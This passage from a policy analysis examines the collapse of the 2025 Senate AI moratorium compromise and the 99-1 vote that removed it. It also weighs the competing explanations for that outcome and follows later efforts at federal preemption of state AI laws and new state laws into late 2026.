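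Cantwell went further in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, warning that social media companies would use the clause against pending lawsuits, including one in which dozens of state attorneys general accuse Meta of addicting teenagers to its platforms. That seems plausible for cases brought by states but is less clear for those brought by families, for the same reason that the moratorium may not have covered victims' lawsuits over deepfakes. She also listed criminal laws on intimate images among those at risk. This contradicted her earlier summary, but she had better grounds this time because the compromise contained no general exemption for criminal penalties.

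Thierer rejected the critics' reading in R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, arguing that generally applicable laws were exempt and that the list "clarifies what was already true". He expected states to find "creative ways to contort" the exemption and regulate AI without naming it.

Thierer may have been right about future laws, since a determined legislature can often find wording that doesn't single out AI. But his reply does not help a state whose law already names AI. It also weakens his case for the pause, because if states could easily draft around it, much of the patchwork would remain. The coalition, which opposed the pause, also expected the patchwork to remain, because states with AI laws and healthy budgets would turn down their share of the $500 million, leaving only a handful of states bound.

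### Preemption without a federal replacement

Supporters were willing to go without most AI-specific state rules for several years even if Congress put nothing in their place, so better drafting would not have settled the whole dispute. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said the moratorium "prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast". Frazier and Thierer argued that the moratorium would not leave a vacuum, because general state laws and all federal laws would still apply and Congress could pass new laws at any time.

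Many opponents did not object to preemption itself. Haykel accepted that uniform national rules could save small companies a lot in legal costs, but he wanted federal protections to replace the state ones. The Fox News article suggested that Congress block only laws modelled on those of California and Colorado, which it described as especially harmful to small developers. Blackburn eventually took a view similar to Haykel's, saying in a statement quoted by The 19th (2025) that until Congress passed KOSA and a privacy law, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

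The supporters' position is easiest to defend for audits of AI developers, where overlapping state rules could be expensive and the benefits are still uncertain. It is much harder to defend for AI companions, because children were already using them and general law mostly offers a remedy after the harm. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall, told Tuquero that for children ten years is "a whole generation". Even five years would have covered most of a child's time at secondary school. The pause might also have lasted longer than planned. The coalition warned that temporary federal moratoria can become permanent, and in 2016 Congress made permanent the Internet Tax Freedom Act, one of the precedents Frazier and Thierer cite.

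Supporters also said Congress needed a pause to write national rules. Yet in 2026, without a moratorium, Cruz's committee approved a bill on children's use of chatbots that he had sponsored with Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, the bill would make companies use the most protective settings by default and take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from materially assisting suicide. The House passed its own package of child online safety bills that year, as Liu reported for Tech Policy Press. Neither vote was enough to make a law, and under the moratorium, a state that wanted similar chatbot rules would have had to wait for Congress to finish.

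## The 99–1 vote, its causes and what it left undecided

On Sunday 29 June 2025, Senator Blackburn, the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version. The next morning, Republicans seemed to have the votes to pass it, according to Nguyen's hour-by-hour account for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. The Senate rejected it about twenty hours later.

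### The compromise collapses

Blackburn wanted to keep Tennessee's AI laws in force and had spent years trying to pass KOSA. The deal's exemptions appeared to cover Tennessee's laws, and she thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance KOSA, according to a Politico report cited in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer.

Common Sense Media now had to oppose two senators it had worked with for years on children's online safety. On 30 June, Common Sense Media (2025) said the pair had written the new language "without our input" and released it late the night before. Steyer hoped to keep working with them, but he said the amendment "would undermine those very efforts" and urged senators to reject it. He also said it was "intended to roll back" what states had done to protect children. That was unfair to at least Blackburn, who apparently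 believed her exemption for child safety would work.

Steyer did not explain in his statement why the exemption would fail, but the coalition's letter of the same day cited the undue-burden clause as the reason. The Institute for Law & AI had published a similar analysis on Sunday night, and several advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders on Monday, according to Transformer.

Blackburn pulled out at about eight that evening. She thanked Cruz for his efforts but called the wording "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", and said it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to Axios. She wanted Congress to pass KOSA and a privacy law before preempting state AI laws.

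Cantwell and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Cantwell then introduced the same amendment with Blackburn, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Blackburn's sponsorship probably made it easier for other Republicans to support. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for the amendment, it needed four Republican votes to pass. Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky supported it, and Susan Collins of Maine joined them later that evening.

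At about four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The vote took place during a vote-a-rama, a session in which senators can force votes on any number of amendments to a budget bill. This one ran to a record 45 rounds.

### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

Cruz voted to remove his own provision, though he had not changed his mind about state AI laws. Within days, he and Representative Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had both said on record that they wanted to preempt those laws some other way. Once Collins had joined the other side, Cruz was going to lose, so he had little reason to make his colleagues cast an unpopular vote.

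Other Republicans had been waiting for President Trump to endorse the five-year compromise, which he had reportedly approved over the weekend. Lobbyists expected him to do so publicly at about one in the morning, which would have given wavering senators some political cover, but he never did. According to Nguyen, the remaining Republicans gave up when it became clear that he would stay silent.

Even the single vote against the amendment, cast by Tillis, is hard to read as support for the moratorium. According to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, he was voting against every amendment on principle. He had also just announced his retirement.

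A fairer count of the opposition might be a little over fifty. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025), Steyer thanked eight senators by name, including four Republicans: Blackburn, Collins, Roger Marshall of Kansas and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. Adding Hawley and Paul brings the total to six Republicans, or 53 votes if every Democrat held firm. The estimate is rough, since we can't tell from the statement when Marshall and Murkowski made up their minds, but it suggests that opponents had a narrow majority before the vote became lopsided at the end.

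Steyer more or less acknowledged this when he called the result "a victory for everyone", especially children, but added that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived". He also said the ban "had no business being in a budget bill", an argument his side had dropped after the parliamentarian's ruling. He and the committee both described the provision the Senate removed as a ten-year ban, so the five-year version apparently never made it into the bill.

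### What turned the vote

Most accounts of the reversal rely on people who took part in it, and they disagree about who deserves the credit.

Axios emphasises advocates' warnings that states could lose their broadband grants. The warnings brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian, which helps to explain why Republicans had to correct the text on 27 June. But the provision still seemed to have enough votes on Monday morning, so the warnings do not explain the reversal three days after the correction. The broadband dispute may have made some senators from rural states less willing to defend the provision, but neither Axios nor Nguyen identifies anyone who switched because of it.

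Axios also credits the groups that attacked the loophole in the compromise, an explanation that fits the timing much better. The legal analysis came out on Sunday night, advocates pressed the point on Monday, and Blackburn withdrew that evening for much the same reason. In a later article, Axios named her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety as her main motives. One of those laws, the ELVIS Act on imitated voices, had been the institute's main example. Transformer similarly reports that Blackburn accepted a deal that she thought exempted the laws she cared about, and backed out when she learned that it might not.

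The most colourful account comes from Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who hosts *War Room*, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project. Davis took over the first hour of Monday's show to attack the compromise. Bannon then told Blackburn by phone that his audience would back her if she abandoned it. Republican staffers and conservative lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible for the result. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, said events went "basically" as they described. Bannon also announced Blackburn's decision on air about two hours before she confirmed it, which is good evidence that he was in touch with her.

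It is weaker evidence that he persuaded her. Her office disputed that he had, and she had opposed the moratorium long before he took it up that Monday. By Davis's own count, 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times, an average of only 90 contacts per senator. He also claimed to have told "the key people" in the administration not to support the ban. Trump's silence is consistent with this, but Axios found it unclear where everyone in the White House stood, and Trump may simply have wanted his tax bill passed without another fight.

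Bannon and Davis probably did more to widen the margin of the vote than to change Blackburn's mind. She had her own reasons to leave the deal, though the promise of support from Trump's base must have made leaving less risky. Most of the other Republicans had said nothing against the moratorium, and they were more likely to respond to angry calls from conservative voters than to a legal analysis of one clause.

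Earlier opposition from state officials contributed to the outcome. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, as did 37 state attorneys general according to Nguyen, or 40 according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Blackburn had joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington for an online discussion of the ban on 18 June, so she had heard the objections from her own state. But most of this opposition was public before the weekend and had not stopped her from making a deal.

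Republican senators also had reason to drop the provision because it could lose the bill votes in the House. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the bill in May without knowing that it contained the moratorium. On 3 June she promised to vote against the bill if it returned to the House with the moratorium still in it. Her threat was serious because the House had passed its version by a single vote. Adam Thierer, however, thought fear of a primary challenge might keep Republicans like her from opposing the bill.

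### Common Sense Media's share of the credit

The evidence linking the organisation to the result is circumstantial. On 27 and 28 June, as the coalition was writing to congressional leaders, Cantwell's office released statements and letters against the moratorium from hundreds of organisations and elected officials, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. But Cantwell already opposed the moratorium, and Blackburn still agreed the compromise with Cruz on 29 June.

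The coalition's letter of 30 June is a more plausible influence on Blackburn because it attacked the language she rejected that evening. But the Institute for Law & AI had already made the same objection, and no public evidence shows which of the two she or her staff read, or when. Common Sense Media's long work with her on children's safety presumably gave it a hearing in her office, but it was not consulted on the compromise.

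Neither Blackburn nor her staff is on record as saying that Common Sense Media influenced her. Axios, Nguyen and Transformer do not mention the organisation in their accounts of the vote. Axios refers only to "more than 100 groups" that campaigned for consumers and children, while Transformer credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI, among others. Transformer's account may slightly understate Common Sense Media's part, since Encode was Common Sense Media's coalition partner and the account focused mainly on what the vote meant for groups that worry about extreme risks from AI.

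Common Sense Media may well have influenced the vote more broadly by helping to make the moratorium a children's issue for other senators. Blackburn already saw it as one, having worked on KOSA for years. According to Transformer, the moratorium would probably have passed if it had covered only state laws on extreme risks. If so, it failed largely because it also threatened laws on children and artists, and Common Sense Media had been talking about children for seven weeks.

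### New attempts at preemption

The victory may have hurt KOSA, the organisation's main federal bill. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist at the firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that Blackburn's retreat had "frozen whatever momentum was left" behind the bill, because colleagues would trust her less. A senior Democratic aide thought the opposite, arguing that Congress now had to pass its own laws because it had refused to stop the states. KOSA was still stuck a year later, as Hoefer's view would predict, but this is weak evidence because the bill had already been stuck for three years before the vote.

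Steyer expected preemption to return. In July he published an opinion article in The Hill, *The AI law moratorium isn't dead yet*, naming a separate bill, the annual defence bill and an end-of-year spending bill as possible routes. He repeated the claim that four in five Americans were on his side, which rested on the loaded poll statement. His evidence on AI companions was stronger. Common Sense Media had found in its research that three-quarters of teenagers had used them, and had concluded from its own tests that nobody under 18 should. Congress was unlikely to pass anything that strict, so the organisation had a practical reason to want states free to go further than federal law.

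He was right about the defence bill, formally the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). By 19 November, Republicans were circulating new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Opponents wrote to congressional leaders the same day (Demand Progress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA*, 2025). This time Trump backed the idea openly. In a letter from his office (2025), Sen. Markey reminded his fellow Democrats of the 99–1 vote, but he also asked them to "stand united" against the whole defence bill if it included preemption. That request suggests that the vote did not reflect opposition to preemption from all 99 senators.

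In December, House majority leader Steve Scalise announced that the defence bill would not include preemption, according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, a release from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*, it also told the Commerce Department to cut BEAD funding for states that had passed such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depended on the lawsuits and the funding cuts. PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states* reports that Colorado's attorney general had already warned that his state would sue if Trump signed it.

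In Common Sense Media's *Comment on Executive Order, “Ensuring A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2025), Steyer called the order "an outrageous betrayal of the states" and accused the White House of holding broadband money hostage, much as opponents had accused Cruz of doing in June. He did not mention that the order purported to exempt child safety laws. Fairplay, his coalition partner, addressed the exemption in *AI executive order still puts children at risk* (2025), doubting that it would hold and recalling that supporters of the moratorium had made similar promises.

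### Preemption in exchange for KOSA

In 2025, Common Sense Media could argue that the moratorium offered families nothing in return for the state laws it would have blocked. That argument became harder to make in 2026, when the White House began offering families something in return.

The White House sent Congress recommendations for a federal AI law in March. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), Steyer welcomed federal action but said he "fundamentally" disagreed with preempting the states. He said Congress could "set the floor" and states should be free to build on it because they move faster. His position had not really changed. He had asked for national rules in May 2025, and on the day of the Senate vote he had said that states must keep their "fundamental right to lead". But during the moratorium debate he had not had to say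 whether good federal rules would make preemption acceptable, and in 2026 he made clear that they would not.

Blackburn's answer was closer to yes. By June 2026 she was negotiating with the White House over a deal that would preempt some state AI laws. In return, the administration would support KOSA, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, a bill to protect people from unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. Stan (2026) notes in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that free speech groups objected. The terms closely matched what Blackburn had wanted a year earlier, when she refused to block state laws "until" Congress passed its own protections. On Steyer's terms, even a strong version of KOSA would not make the trade acceptable unless states could still add to it.

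The talks soon ran into trouble. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reports that child safety groups were uneasy about preemption and that White House officials disagreed about how far it should go. The two chambers also disagreed sharply about KOSA itself. Blackburn insisted on a "duty of care", which would make platforms take reasonable steps to reduce harm from features such as endless scrolling and recommendation algorithms, but the House version left it out. Without that duty, states would be trading some of their own powers for a much weaker federal law.

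The House passed its child safety package by a large majority on 29 June 2026, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called the package "toothless", and a Senate committee later advanced four of its own bills on addictive design and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

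Three other proposals, unlike the 2025 moratorium, combined preemption with federal rules for AI developers. Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium, joined the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill to let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In October, the AI company Anthropic circulated a draft that would displace some state laws, including California's transparency law for the most advanced models. After criticism, the company said it would revise the preemption wording, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

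None of this appears to have become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January, when any bill the old Congress has not passed will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the new majority's plans for AI are still unclear and that states may move faster. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30.

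### Laws that states have passed since

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 child online safety bills. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires companies that run companion chatbots to maintain crisis protocols, offer parental controls and undergo outside audits of child safety. AB 1709 bars platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay, personalised feeds and other features that the law treats as addictive.

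Adam's Law regulates an AI product by name, so the House moratorium would almost certainly have blocked it until 2035. AB 1709 would have had a better chance of surviving because it covers features such as autoplay that don't need AI, but its limits on personalised feeds would probably have been challenged in court. Under the Senate's final version, California could apparently have kept both laws by turning down its share of the new $500 million.
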